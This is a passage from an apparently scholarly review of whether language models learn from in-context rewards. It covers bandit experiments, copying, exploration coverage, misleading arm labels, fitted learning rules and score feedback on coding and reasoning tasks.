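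Copying can also outweigh a plain report of failure. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six instruction-tuned models, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion weights, on tool calls, which are commands that a model writes for other software to run. For a call that was bound to fail, adding the failed attempt and its error message to the context raised the call's probability among four candidates from 0.06 to 0.54 on average. Most of the rise remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, and Gumaan attributes 83% of the effect to the presence of the call in the text. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect, but an instruction not to repeat failed calls did not reduce it.

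Within each model family, the larger model copied less but did not make better use of the error message. The experiment provides more evidence about copying than about reward, because an error message is verbal feedback and all six models were tiny by current standards. Copying also occurs outside bandits and single tool calls. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that models in long tasks imitate their own earlier replies, more strongly as the context grows. A longer record of rewards therefore gives a model more evidence but also more text to copy.

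### Buttons never pressed

The larger Gemma models rarely copied, but they explored little. Schmied and colleagues measured coverage, the share of buttons a model had pressed at least once, over 64 games of 50 presses. When the models reasoned step by step before choosing among ten buttons, the 2-billion-parameter model reached 40% coverage, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models reached 65%. Coverage hardly grew after about ten presses. With twenty buttons, the largest models, still reasoning step by step, reached only 45%. Without reasoning, all three models covered about 25% of the ten buttons.

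Coverage also depended on the options' names. When the researchers replaced the colours with numbers, the 27-billion-parameter model tried almost 90% of the options when there were ten and 60% when there were twenty. Numbering may lead the model to work through the options in order, although the researchers did not test that explanation.

Making the models try every button once at the start reduced regret more than any other aid, and the 27-billion-parameter model came close to UCB. That model could choose well once it had results for every button, so its main difficulty was trying them all without being made to.

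Training with reinforcement learning raised the smallest model's coverage by 12 points, and a bonus for untried buttons during training helped further. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), training a 7-billion-parameter model on bandits lowered its regret but made suffix failures more frequent. In each game, the trained model tended to choose the best arm either almost always or hardly ever.

### Knowing and doing

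A model can also work out the right choice and then make a different one, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. To measure it, Schmied and colleagues told the 27-billion-parameter model to write down the UCB algorithm, compute each button's UCB value and press the button with the highest value. The model played 64 games of 50 presses and could write up to 2,048 tokens before each press. A rationale counted as correct if it ranked the right button first, even if the arithmetic was slightly off.

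By this standard, 87% of the rationales were correct (the appendix gives 89%). Even after a correct rationale, the model usually took the greedy action, defined here as the button with the highest total among those already tried. The published figures for how often it did so disagree. The introduction gives 64% of the actions that followed a correct rationale, while the results section gives 58% greedy and 21% optimal. The figures in the results section look like shares of all actions, because they come from a table row that adds up to 87%. If so, the model took the greedy action after about 67% of correct rationales and the optimal action after about 24%.

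UCB gives an untried button an infinite bonus, so it tries every button before it returns to any. Once the model has tried them all, the best button it has tried is the best overall, and the researchers count pressing it as optimal. Every greedy error is therefore a press of a familiar button while another remained untried. The gap in this experiment is again largely due to low coverage.

In the example that the paper prints, the model had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It correctly wrote that the untried buttons had infinite totals, but then wrote that green had the highest total and pressed green. The mistake was already in the written reasoning, so this isn't a clean case of correct knowledge followed by a wrong act. Green did have a higher average reward than blue, which means the model computed values from the feedback and acted on them but failed to act on the bonus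 for exploring.

Smaller models may fail earlier, at identifying the best arm. *PaperGuide* (2026) includes a three-arm version of this test, in which Qwen2.5-7B identified the best arm in only 13.7% of steps. It chose that arm in 41.6% of those steps, or 5.7% of all steps. The 41.6% is higher than Gemma's rate, but the two are hardly comparable, because a player with only three arms soon runs out of untried ones.

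*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) proposes that a model may know a good strategy but be unable to carry it out because the strategy requires random choices, which language models make poorly. This could matter for a strategy such as Thompson sampling, but it cannot explain Gemma's errors, because UCB involves no randomness once the totals are known. There is also some evidence that written reasoning steers the choice. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), Cambridge researchers took reasoning from one decision in a simple grid world and inserted it into another. When they forced the model to act, it followed the inserted reasoning.

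Much stronger models also show a gap between diagnosis and decision on harder tasks. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. The models had to infer hidden problems, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, from noisy symptoms. All four named 84% to 88% of the problems, usually within a week, but their scores ranged from 0.62 down to −0.23. On this scale, a simple ordering rule that ignores the symptoms scores 0, and a program that reasons exactly from the same observations scores 1. The two models that scored below the simple rule had named the problems slightly faster than the other two. However, the highest UCB total determines which option to choose, whereas a correct diagnosis in this task still left the models to weigh the costs of several remedies.

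### Names that suggest a reward

Austin and colleagues set reward against the meaning of the arms' names. The three arms paid 75, 50 and 25 on average over ten rounds, and only the names changed between conditions. One condition used the names "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward". These matched the payouts in the helpful version, but in the misleading version the researchers swapped the top and bottom names, so "Highest Reward" paid 25 on average. Another condition used words of praise and disapproval, such as "excellent" and "awful". The table shows regret on the same 0-to-1 scale as before.

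| Model | Meaningless names | Ranks, helpful | Ranks, misleading | Praise words, helpful | Praise words, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

UCB scores 0.15 whatever the arms are named, because it tries each arm once and the two worse arms lose it 25 and 50 points out of a possible loss of 500. A score below 0.15 means that the player left at least one arm untried. With helpful rank names, Qwen chose "Highest Reward" in every round of every game, so its perfect score did not depend on the feedback.

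Each figure comes from only ten games, so small differences mean little, but the rise from 0.00 to 0.79 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The table covers only the games without noise. In the noisy games, Qwen's regret under misleading ranks was 0.87 or 0.88. When the researchers gave it the raw list of results instead of each arm's average, it never left the misleading arm, and its regret was 1.00.

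Qwen's regret mainly shows that the names stopped it from exploring, not that they outweighed the rewards it saw. A model that presses "Highest Reward" and gets 25 has no evidence against the name, because the other arms might give even less. It can get such evidence only by trying another arm, and Qwen tried an average of 1.7 of the three arms. Warning Qwen that the names might mislead reduced its regret to 0.47, and adding an instruction to explore reduced it to about 0.25.

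Gemini was affected far less, but its regret still rose to 0.60 with five arms and misleading ranks. It also scored 0.56 in a clothing recommendation game where the arms were named after ordinary garments and the best one did not suit the weather. In one of these games, set in a cold climate, a flannel shirt had given a reward of 25 and a T-shirt 50, and Gemini had never tried the tank top, which would have given 75. In its written reasoning, Gemini rejected the tank top as a poor choice for cold weather. It then went back to the flannel shirt because it suited the climate and might be better than its average suggested, and later returned to the T-shirt because its average was higher.

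### Size and reasoning

Larger models did better only up to a point. With meaningless names, Qwen3-8B scored 0.40 and usually tried only one or two of the three arms, while Qwen3-14B scored 0.17, about the same as the 32-billion-parameter model. But with misleading ranks, Qwen3-14B scored 0.49 and the larger model 0.79, so increasing model size did not reliably reduce the influence of the names.

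Gemini's advantage may come from reasoning. Austin and colleagues limited Qwen and OLMo to 150 tokens of reasoning per choice and gave Gemini no limit. But Gemini also differs in training and probably in size, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Guiomar and colleagues ran the same model with more and less reasoning, which gives a closer comparison. By the end of their longest games, the button GPT-5 pressed had a 61% probability of being the biased one with extended reasoning and about 25% without it, which is chance level. The blocked buttons in their game also help to separate persistence from use of the evidence, because a player who merely persists with a favourite has no basis for choosing another button when the favourite is blocked. People chose the next most likely button more reliably than the models did, even when the models reasoned at length.

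### Rewards below zero

Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every reward, so that the arms gave rewards of −25, −50 and −75. The best arm and the gaps between arms stayed the same, and UCB still tried all three, but the models explored much more. With misleading ranks, Qwen's regret fell from 0.79 to 0.17, and it tried every arm in every game. OLMo's regret fell from 0.79 to 0.28. Gemini already explored almost fully in most conditions, so it had little room to change.

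The researchers' explanation is that pretraining gives a model a sense of the scale on which rewards usually fall, so it treats a negative number as a sign that something went badly. This resembles a prediction error in which the expectation comes from pretraining rather than from the record. A simple Rescorla-Wagner learner whose estimates start at zero would behave similarly. With a learning rate of 0.3, a reward of 25 raises its estimate for the first arm to 7.5, above the estimates for the untried arms, so it chooses that arm again. A reward of −75 lowers the estimate to −22.5, so it tries another arm.

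A minus sign alone could also prompt a model to switch arms. In ordinary text, people who report a bad result often try something else next, and a model could continue that pattern without comparing quantities. To separate the effects of sign and size, the researchers fixed the model's first choice, gave it a single reward between −2 and 2, and recorded whether it switched arms on the next turn, repeating this 20 times for each value and setting. For Qwen and OLMo, switching became much more likely when the reward was just below zero, while the size of the reward had no consistent effect.

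If the models were comparing the reward with an expectation near zero, −2 should cause more switching than −0.1, unless any shortfall is enough to trigger a switch. This result therefore weakly supports the idea that the models respond to the reward's sign. The reward's size did seem to matter over a wider range. When the researchers divided the positive rewards by 100, so that "Highest Reward" gave 0.25 instead of 25, Qwen's regret with misleading ranks fell from 0.79 to 0.42 and OLMo's from 0.79 to 0.54. Both models may have expected more than a fraction of a point from an arm with that name.

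### Does an expectation from a label count?

An expectation based on a label meets two of the criteria for a reward expectancy. It concerns a particular action, and it guides choice, as Qwen's repeated choice of the arm labeled "Highest Reward" shows. But it is not built from feedback, because Qwen would have made the same first choice whatever reward the arm gave. Before any reward arrives, such an expectation is a prediction of reward but not a reward expectancy in the sense used here.

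A learner that trusts misleading arm names can update on reward and still miss the best arm. Suppose it starts with estimates of 75, 50 and 25 for "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward", has a learning rate of 0.3, and always picks the arm with the highest estimate. Its first two pulls of "Highest Reward" give 25 each, lowering that arm's estimate to 60 and then to 49.5. It switches to "Intermediate Reward", which gives exactly the 50 it expects, and stays there for the remaining eight rounds. It never tries "Lowest Reward", the best arm, and its regret is 0.60.

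This learner meets all four criteria but does almost as badly as Qwen and OLMo, so high regret under misleading names does not show that a model ignored the feedback. A clearer test would give the model several past results for every arm, so that it did not need to explore, and then swap either the rewards or the names. The share of choices that followed each swap would show how much the model relied on rewards rather than names.

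## Learning rules fitted to the models' choices

Psychologists can't directly observe the value a person expects from each option, so they estimate it from the person's choices. They assume a learning rule and find the settings under which it best predicts those choices. Since 2024, researchers have applied the same method to language models, and simple learning rules often describe the models' choices well. A good fit does not establish that the person or model has such expected values.

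### From choices to expected values

The analyst starts with a record of choices and rewards and guesses two settings, the learning rate and the slope b of the softmax, which psychologists call the inverse temperature. With these settings, the Rescorla-Wagner rule and the softmax give a probability for each choice the player made. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood. A computer tries other settings and keeps those with the highest likelihood.

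A fitted learning rate near 1 means that the estimate of an arm's value depends almost entirely on its latest reward. At an inverse temperature of 5, with rewards of 0 and 1, an arm gets 62% of the choices if its estimate is 0.1 higher than the other's, and 92% if it is 0.5 higher. In a short record, a higher value of one parameter can partly make up for a lower value of the other, because small changes in the estimates with a high inverse temperature produce much the same choices as large changes with a low one.

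The earlier record of eight pulls shows how such a fit can fail. With a learning rate of 0.3 and an inverse temperature of 5, the likelihood of those choices is about 0.000002, compared with 0.004 for tossing a coin. At any learning rate, every pull after the first went to an arm whose estimate was no higher than the other's, so the best inverse temperature is 0, which is the same as tossing a coin. A rule that ignores the rewards and repeats the last arm with probability 5/7 has a likelihood of 0.008.

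A rule with more settings can always fit at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so analysts penalise the extra settings. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k × ln(N) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of settings, N is the number of choices and L is the highest likelihood the rule can reach. The preferred rule is the one with the lowest score. In a record of 96 choices, an extra setting lowers the score only if it makes the record almost ten times as likely.

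### Learning more from wins than from losses

Schubert and colleagues used this score on the casino games that Claude v1.3 played at temperature 0, without written reasoning. Each of the 50 runs had 96 visits, and each machine paid half a dollar with a probability of either 0.25 or 0.75. They compared the ordinary Rescorla-Wagner rule with a version that has two learning rates:

V_new = V + a₊(r − V) if the reward was better than expected

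V_new = V + a₋(r − V) if it was worse

The version with two learning rates fitted better, with an average posterior probability of 0.93. The fitted rates were 0.87 for better-than-expected results and 0.10 for worse ones. With these rates, a machine's estimated value rises from 25 cents to about 47 after one win, then takes six losses in a row to fall back below 25. Psychologists call this tendency to learn more from better-than-expected results an optimism bias, and people show a milder form of it in the same task.

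The asymmetry changed with the wording of the record. In a second task, the prompt also included what the other machine would have paid. For that machine, the pattern reversed, with a higher fitted rate for disappointing results than for good ones. In a third task, some lines of the record listed plays by "someone else". Claude's own plays still gave unequal rates, 0.35 and 0.08, but a single rate was enough for the other player's results.

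*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) compared 35 models on ten behavioural measures, including the learning rate and the optimism bias, defined as a₊ − a₋. It used nearly the same casino game, run ten times per model. In the seven well-known models of the time that the paper highlights, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, learning rates were generally high. Almost all seven had a very strong optimism bias, with Google's text-bison as the exception. The set included a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights that had only been pretrained, so fine-tuning probably didn't cause the pattern.

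### The optimist who learns nothing

A fit of this kind can make a player who ignores rewards look strongly optimistic. Suppose a player pulls arm A every time, A pays half the time, both estimates start at 0.5 and the inverse temperature is 5. With a single small learning rate, A's estimate stays near 0.5, so the rule predicts each pull with only about 50% probability. With two rates, the fit can set the rate to 1 for good results and 0 for bad ones. A's estimate then jumps to 1 at the first win and stays there, and the rule predicts A with 92% probability. If the record also shows B's results, the best rates for B are 0 for good results and 1 for bad ones. B's estimate then drops to 0 at its first loss, and the predicted probability of A rises to 99%.

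Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, raise this problem for experiments with people. Fitting a rule that ignores the tendency to repeat choices can produce unequal learning rates as a statistical bias. They propose a hybrid rule with both unequal rates and a repetition term. Fitting this rule to simulated choices identified which process had produced them.

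Neither Schubert and colleagues nor Coda-Forno and colleagues included a repetition term. A tendency to repeat its own choices could have produced all three of Claude's patterns. It would look like optimism about the chosen machine and pessimism about the other, and would leave the rates for someone else's results equal, because Claude did not choose those plays. Schubert and colleagues caution that some other process might explain the fitted rates.

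The team also trained small transformers from scratch on these tasks until the networks outplayed both Claude and people. Fits to these networks showed the same asymmetries. The researchers conclude that unequal updating is rational in such tasks. Good play could also produce these fits without optimism, since a good player soon settles on one machine and stays with it.

The rewards Claude earned are better evidence that it learned from feedback than the learning rates fitted to its choices. Its final regret fell from 0.07 to 0.02 when the record included results for the unchosen machine, and by the same amount when the record included another player's results. A model that only repeated its own choices would not have improved in either case. Claude therefore used the payoffs in the record, even if the fitted rates do not describe how it used them.

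### Better than the machine next to it

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, tested whether models' choices between machines depend on how much each machine pays or on how it compares with the machine it was paired with. In one of their five tasks, the machines came in fixed pairs that paid about 15 and 18 dollars, 21 and 24, 27 and 30, and 33 and 36. After each choice, the model was shown what both machines had paid. A test without feedback then offered every possible pairing. The 21-dollar machine pays more than the 18-dollar one, but it had been the worse machine in its training pair, while the 18-dollar machine had been the better one in its own.

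The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mixtral and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. All four were fine-tuned, and the prompt told them not to explain their choices. In this task, a perfect player picks the machine that ranked higher in its original pair 62.5% of the time. The models did so 72% of the time with a plain record, and 93% of the time when each line of the record also compared the two payoffs. Across all five tasks, the comparisons raised accuracy in training from 75% to 82% but lowered it in the final test from 77% to 73%.

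The researchers then fitted eight rules. In the fullest one, the value of a payoff is a mixture:

v = (1 − w) × absolute payoff + w × payoff relative to the other machine

Both payoffs are on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fitted w was 0.13 for plain records and 0.26 for records with comparisons. The rule also had separate learning rates for confirming and contradicting results. A result counts as confirming if the chosen machine did better than expected or the other did worse. With plain records, the rates were 0.48 and 0.17, so an estimate moved about halfway towards a confirming result but about a sixth of the way towards a contradicting one.

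All the rules allowed for a preference for the machine listed first, and the fitted preference roughly tripled the odds of choosing it. None had a term for repeating earlier choices, so the gap between 0.48 and 0.17 is open to the same doubt as Claude's optimism. Hayes and colleagues note a related problem, which is that a rule with no relative values reproduced part of the relative-value bias. A higher learning rate for confirming results makes a player repeat its choices, and repetition favours machines that won their pairs. The rules with relative values still fitted better in most tasks.

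The final test also gives evidence that does not depend on a fitted learning rule. Most of its pairings were new, so the record contained no earlier choice between those two machines to copy. A player who always took the machine that had won its pair would be right about 70% of the time at best, averaged over the five tasks. The models averaged 77% with plain records, and GPT-4 reached 85% across both prompts, so they must have used the size of the payoffs to some extent.

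Hayes and colleagues also tested Gemma 7B, which had no fine-tuning, on the task with four pairs. It picked the machine with the better standing 61% of the time when the prompt gave plain records and 91% of the time when the prompt spelled out the comparisons. A perfect player would pick that machine at least 61% of the time, so only the result with comparisons is evidence of a bias in this pretrained model.

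### Fits to newer models

Researchers have since fitted learning rules to newer models, but few of these fits test the same asymmetry. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 the Iowa Gambling Task. In this task, two decks of cards pay well at first but lose money in the long run, and two others pay less but make money overall. All five models beat the 120 human participants and had higher fitted learning rates.

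A high value in Li and colleagues' decay rule means something different from a high rate in *CogBench*. Under the decay rule, old outcomes fade over time, and a high value means that they keep more of their weight. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a high value means that old outcomes lose their weight quickly. Every model except GPT-4o also reacted more strongly to penalties than people did. This neither supports nor refutes the optimism bias, because the fitted parameter measures how much a loss counts, not how far an estimate moves after a disappointing outcome.

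*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) comes closer to a replication. It models Gemini 2.5 Pro's play in a repeated game as a short program that has separate learning rates for wins and losses, a term for repeating moves, and a model of the opponent. Having separate rates allows for an asymmetry but does not show which rate is larger.

*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* also included a repetition term. With two arms, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 answering without reasoning repeated their choices less than people did. With four arms and changing rewards, the models showed no consistent pattern. The researchers also fitted their rule to the choices of UCB, Thompson sampling and a mostly greedy program. All three appeared to favour repeating choices, although none is programmed to, because they keep choosing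 the arm that looks best until new results change its estimate. The effects of learning can therefore show up in the repetition term, and those of repetition in the learning rate.

### Two equal planets

Wang and colleagues fitted learning rules to the choices of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek, which again had one output token per choice. Besides the game in which Planet X was better, they ran a version in which both planets had a 0.25 probability of yielding gold. People in an earlier experiment divided their visits almost evenly between the planets, but the models usually kept choosing the same one. At the strictest sampling setting, GPT-4.1 made at least 80% of its visits to a single planet in 90% of runs, Gemini in 95% and DeepSeek in 97%.

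The models' habit of starting with X, the first label in the prompt, partly explains this, because an early reward there gave them a reason to stay. But at one setting, DeepSeek's visits were split evenly between the planets overall, while individual runs heavily favored one planet or the other, so about half the runs must have settled on Y. Those runs probably switched after early losses on X. Later losses had little effect. At the strictest setting, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9%.

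Wang and colleagues fitted a Rescorla-Wagner rule with a single learning rate. Across models and settings, the typical rate was between 0.09 and 0.22 with equal planets and between 0.17 and 0.33 when X was better. They capped the inverse temperature at 5, and with equal planets every estimate of it was above 4.998. They argue that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically, so early luck leads to a lasting preference. They deny that the cap distorts the result, but they suggest adding a repetition term in future work, which might show that the rule itself was wrong.

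Some arithmetic suggests that the cap mattered. If gold counts as 1, the estimate for a planet that pays a quarter of the time stays near 0.25, and the other planet's estimate cannot fall below 0. At an inverse temperature of 5, the rule then predicts a switch on at least 22% of visits, many times the observed rate. Matching a rate of 3% would require an inverse temperature of about 14, or a repetition term. Hayes and colleagues, whose payoffs were also on a scale from 0 to 1, found an average inverse temperature of 20 in training. The cap also makes the low learning rates uncertain, because the fit may have shifted them to compensate for an inverse temperature that could not go high enough.

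### Different procedures, the same numbers

Even a rule that fits perfectly leaves open how the player arrives at its estimates. An ordinary average can be written as error correction:

new average = old average + (1/n) × (r − old average)

Here n is the number of times the arm has been pulled, including the new pull. If an arm has won on two of four pulls and wins on the fifth, the average rises from 0.5 by a fifth of the difference between 1 and 0.5, to 0.6. Dividing three wins by five pulls gives the same answer. This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate of 1/n. A player who recounts the whole record before every choice therefore produces the same estimates as one who stores a value and corrects it this way.

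Bayesian estimates can take this form too, as Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, show for a simple two-armed bandit. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* builds its fits on such an estimate, which moves by a share of the prediction error that depends on the player's uncertainty:

share = uncertainty / (uncertainty + noise)

In the paper's two-armed game, the initial uncertainty has a variance of 100 and the noise has a variance of 10, so the first reward moves the estimate 91% of the way toward the observed reward, the second 48% and the third 32%. Fitting a constant learning rate would give an intermediate value, even though the player's rate fell with each reward.

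With a learning rate of 1, the estimate is simply the last reward from that arm. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* gives an example from people choosing among four options. The program that best fit their choices seemed to correct the chosen option's value step by step, but the researchers could simplify it to one that overwrote the old value with the latest reward. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) reanalysed seven datasets with 594 people and concluded that a fast working memory and a slow, habit-like process explain learning in these tasks better than standard reinforcement learning does.

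These alternatives are at least as plausible for a language model, which can reread the whole record and often copies from it. A good fit may show that choices depend on past rewards, but it can't show that the model compares each result with what it expected, which is the third criterion for a reward expectancy. Researchers who fitted a similar rule to Llama 3 70B therefore looked for the rule's quantities inside the network. A good fit also can't rule out imitation, because a model that accurately writes an optimistic gambler's next move will have the same fitted learning rates as the gambler.

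### Checks on a fit

The most useful check on a fitted learning rule is to compare it with rival rules, including one that only repeats choices. Another check is parameter recovery, in which the analyst simulates players with known settings and sees whether the fit returns those settings. Fitting the rule to simulated players that only repeat choices would show whether the method detects learning where there is none. The analyst can also test the fitted rule on choices that were not used to fit it.

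| Study | Rules compared | Repetition term | Parameter recovery | Prediction of new choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schubert and colleagues | One learning rate or several | No | None reported | No |
| Coda-Forno and colleagues | None | No | None reported | No |
| Hayes and colleagues | Eight | No | None in the main text | No |
| Wang and colleagues | None | No | None reported | No |
| *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* | Several choice rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, for players left out of the fit |

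In the last of these, the recovery test returned an average repetition bonus of 5.41, close to the true average of 5.45. But the simulated players followed the same rule that the researchers were fitting, so the test shows only that the method works when that rule is correct. When the researchers predicted the choices of players left out of the fit, the choice rule that predicted best differed from one language model to another.

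Predicting new choices is not a sufficient check either. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, simulated a Rescorla-Wagner learner choosing between two arms that paid 80% and 20% of the time and swapped odds after round 50. A rule that usually repeats the last choice predicted this learner reasonably well, because its predictions were wrong mainly when the learner switched arms. When the researchers used this rule to play the game, it stayed with its first arm after the swap.

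The larger Centaur model, built on Llama 3.1 70B, showed the same pattern to some extent. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, report that it predicted people's choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. In the swapped-odds game, Centaur predicted the simulated learner's choices better than the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama did. But when each model played the game itself, Centaur adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all, while ordinary Llama moved to the newly better arm much as the learner had. Llama's switch is evidence that rewards guided its choices, and this evidence does not depend on any fitted learning rate.

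## Numerical scores fed back on real tasks, and what happens when the scores are false

In a bandit game the model only has to name an arm, but on a real task it has to write a whole answer, such as a program or a passage of prose, and it may never give exactly the same answer twice. A score for an earlier answer therefore helps only if the model can work out what made that answer good or bad. Earlier answers can also help without a score, because a model that rereads its own faulty program may notice the bug.

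Most experiments use the same loop as the bandit games. The scaffold collects an attempt from the model, a program or another model scores it, and the scaffold adds the attempt and its score to the prompt for the next try. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds. If the answers improve, the cause may be the scores, the earlier attempts accumulating in the prompt, or the number of tries. Researchers can separate these causes by falsifying the scores, much as reversing the rewards in the eight-pull example distinguished a learner from a copier.

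### Keeping the successes and dropping the failures

In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had models sort short texts into categories. In Banking77, one of their five data sets, a bank customer writes a message such as "It declined my transfer", and the model has to name one of 77 intents without seeing a list of them. After each answer, a sentence in the prompt states whether it was right, without giving the correct intent if it was wrong. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B and Qwen2.5 in sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They answered without written reasoning.

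When the prompt included every attempt, Llama did not learn, and its accuracy on Banking77 fell from 17% to 10% over 10,000 messages. When the scaffold dropped all failed attempts and sampled the answers more randomly, accuracy rose from 15% to 65%. Another version also kept only successes, but included each with a probability of 10% and drew a new selection for every message. It reached 66% and improved more steadily. For comparison, a prompt filled with correct examples from the data set gave 85%.

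In these successful versions, the scaffold around the model used the reward to discard wrong answers, leaving a list of correct examples. Language models are known to learn from such lists, and Monea and colleagues attribute the gains to this ordinary ability combined with exploration. The model had to find the right answers by guessing, but it never had to compare good attempts with bad ones.

A more direct test keeps both kinds of attempt in the prompt and changes the feedback. The table gives Llama's final accuracy with the random selection of attempts. CLINC150 is a similar data set with 150 intents.

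| Feedback in the prompt | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the start | 17% | 25% |
| None | 31% | 39% |
| Inverted | 28% | 45% |
| True, with a tenth of it inverted | 39% | 59% |
| True | 46% | 58% |
| True, successes only | 66% | 81% |

Llama gained 14 points on each data set with no feedback at all, though Monea and colleagues call the gains without true feedback negligible. On Banking77, that is about half of the 29 points it gained with true feedback, so the rest of that gain required the feedback. Seeing earlier messages and its own answers must have helped, perhaps by showing the model what the categories look like.

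The gain without feedback probably depended on the names of the categories. When the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "label5", the models no longer improved without feedback. With feedback and only successes in the prompt, Llama's accuracy on a six-category question set rose from 3% to 84%. With 150 categories, it reached at most 28%.

Llama learned very little from failures. With only failed attempts in the prompt, accuracy rose from 17% to 21% on Banking77 and fell from 25% to 21% on CLINC150. Part of the reason is that ruling out one of 77 answers still leaves 76, so a failure gives little information. But lack of information cannot explain why adding failures to the successes lowered accuracy by 20 points or more. Copying can explain this drop, because every failure puts a wrong answer into the prompt.

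### Ninety percent on the Game of 24

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, kept the failed attempts and reported much stronger results with numerical scores. In the Game of 24, the player uses basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model but can write out steps when prompted, made 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. After each step, a separate call to GPT-4.1 scored the chance of still reaching 24 with the remaining numbers, from 0 for impossible to 3 for certain. These scores were included in the next prompt, labeled "Reward".

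The prompt also included one of two instructions, which alternated between rounds: differ completely from every earlier attempt, or use the earlier attempts to earn a higher reward. The model solved 90% of the problems this way, and 84% when it chose for itself which of the two to do. Best-of-N, which makes independent attempts and keeps the best, solved 49%. Self-Refine and Reflexion, which feed written critiques back to the model, solved 47% and 44%.

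In one of the published prompts, the scores show where an earlier attempt went wrong. The numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. The attempt adds 9 and 10 to get 19, subtracts 13 to get 6, and receives a 3 for each step. It then adds 6 and 4 to get 10 and receives a 0. That last step is the mistake, since multiplying 6 by 4 would have given 24. Although they are only numbers, such scores provide some of the information a critique would. They also give the loop an advantage over best-of-N, which had no step scores, although a program that knew the right answers picked out best-of-N's successes.

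The 90% is the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 50 attempts, so it does not measure how well the model played by the end. An instruction to try something completely different could raise this share without any learning from reward, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. Song and colleagues therefore removed parts of the loop in turn. The model did clearly worse with only the instruction to explore and no scores. It also did worse when all the scores were zero and when the prompt held only the three most recent attempts. A version that included the scores and always asked for a higher reward did about as well as the full method.

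These comparisons suggest that the scores mattered, but they leave some doubt about how. The explore-only version changed the instruction as well as removing the scores. Replacing the scores with zeros also introduced new information, since a zero on this scale means that the step made 24 impossible. A model shown only failures might continue the pattern by writing another, without estimating what any step is worth. Randomly reassigning the scores among the attempts would have kept the mixture of high and low numbers while removing their meaning.

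On ScienceWorld, a text game in which the player carries out simple science experiments, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini averaged a best score of 88 out of 100 with score feedback, compared with 83 with Self-Refine and 75 with best-of-N. The advantage was less clear for a reasoning model. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on solved 80% with score feedback and 83% with Self-Refine. With reasoning switched off, it solved 47% with score feedback and 43% with Self-Refine.

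### Guessing an abstract the model has never seen

In most of these tasks, the model could in principle have found the right answer on its own, but Song and colleagues designed one test in which it could not. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 papers that had appeared after its training data ended and asked it to write the abstracts. The score was ROUGE recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the model's version. The model never saw the real abstract, so the score was its main source of new information about the wording.

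After 200 rounds, the loop reached an average score of 0.59. The best of 1,024 independent attempts reached only 0.44, while Self-Refine stopped improving at 0.45 and Reflexion at 0.46. This is the paper's best evidence for learning from reward, because the loop scored well above the luckiest of many guesses and the model could not check its wording against anything it remembered.

However, recall counts matching words and does not penalise extra ones, so a longer abstract tends to score higher. The model may have learned from the scores to write longer abstracts, which would still be learning from reward. But the abstracts may have grown longer for another reason, such as the instruction to differ from everything already in the prompt. A run with false scores would help to separate these possibilities. Song and colleagues randomised the rewards when they looked for attention heads that respond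 to them, but they report no test of how false scores affect performance.

### The same improvement with false scores

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, ran that test on other tasks. Their main model, Qwen-3.5-9B, worked on 40 short programming problems from each of HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and on 40 ScienceWorld tasks. Each program's score was the share of tests it passed. The model made 50 attempts at each programming problem, with up to ten earlier attempts in the prompt, and played each ScienceWorld task ten times. It had to return only code or a single action, which left no room for written reasoning.

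The researchers compared four versions of the record. One gave the true scores, one flipped them so that the best attempts appeared worst, one replaced them with random scores, and one left them out. All four clearly beat repeated attempts without any record, and they improved by nearly the same amount. On the programming problems, flipped scores did slightly worse than true ones but still far better than no record.

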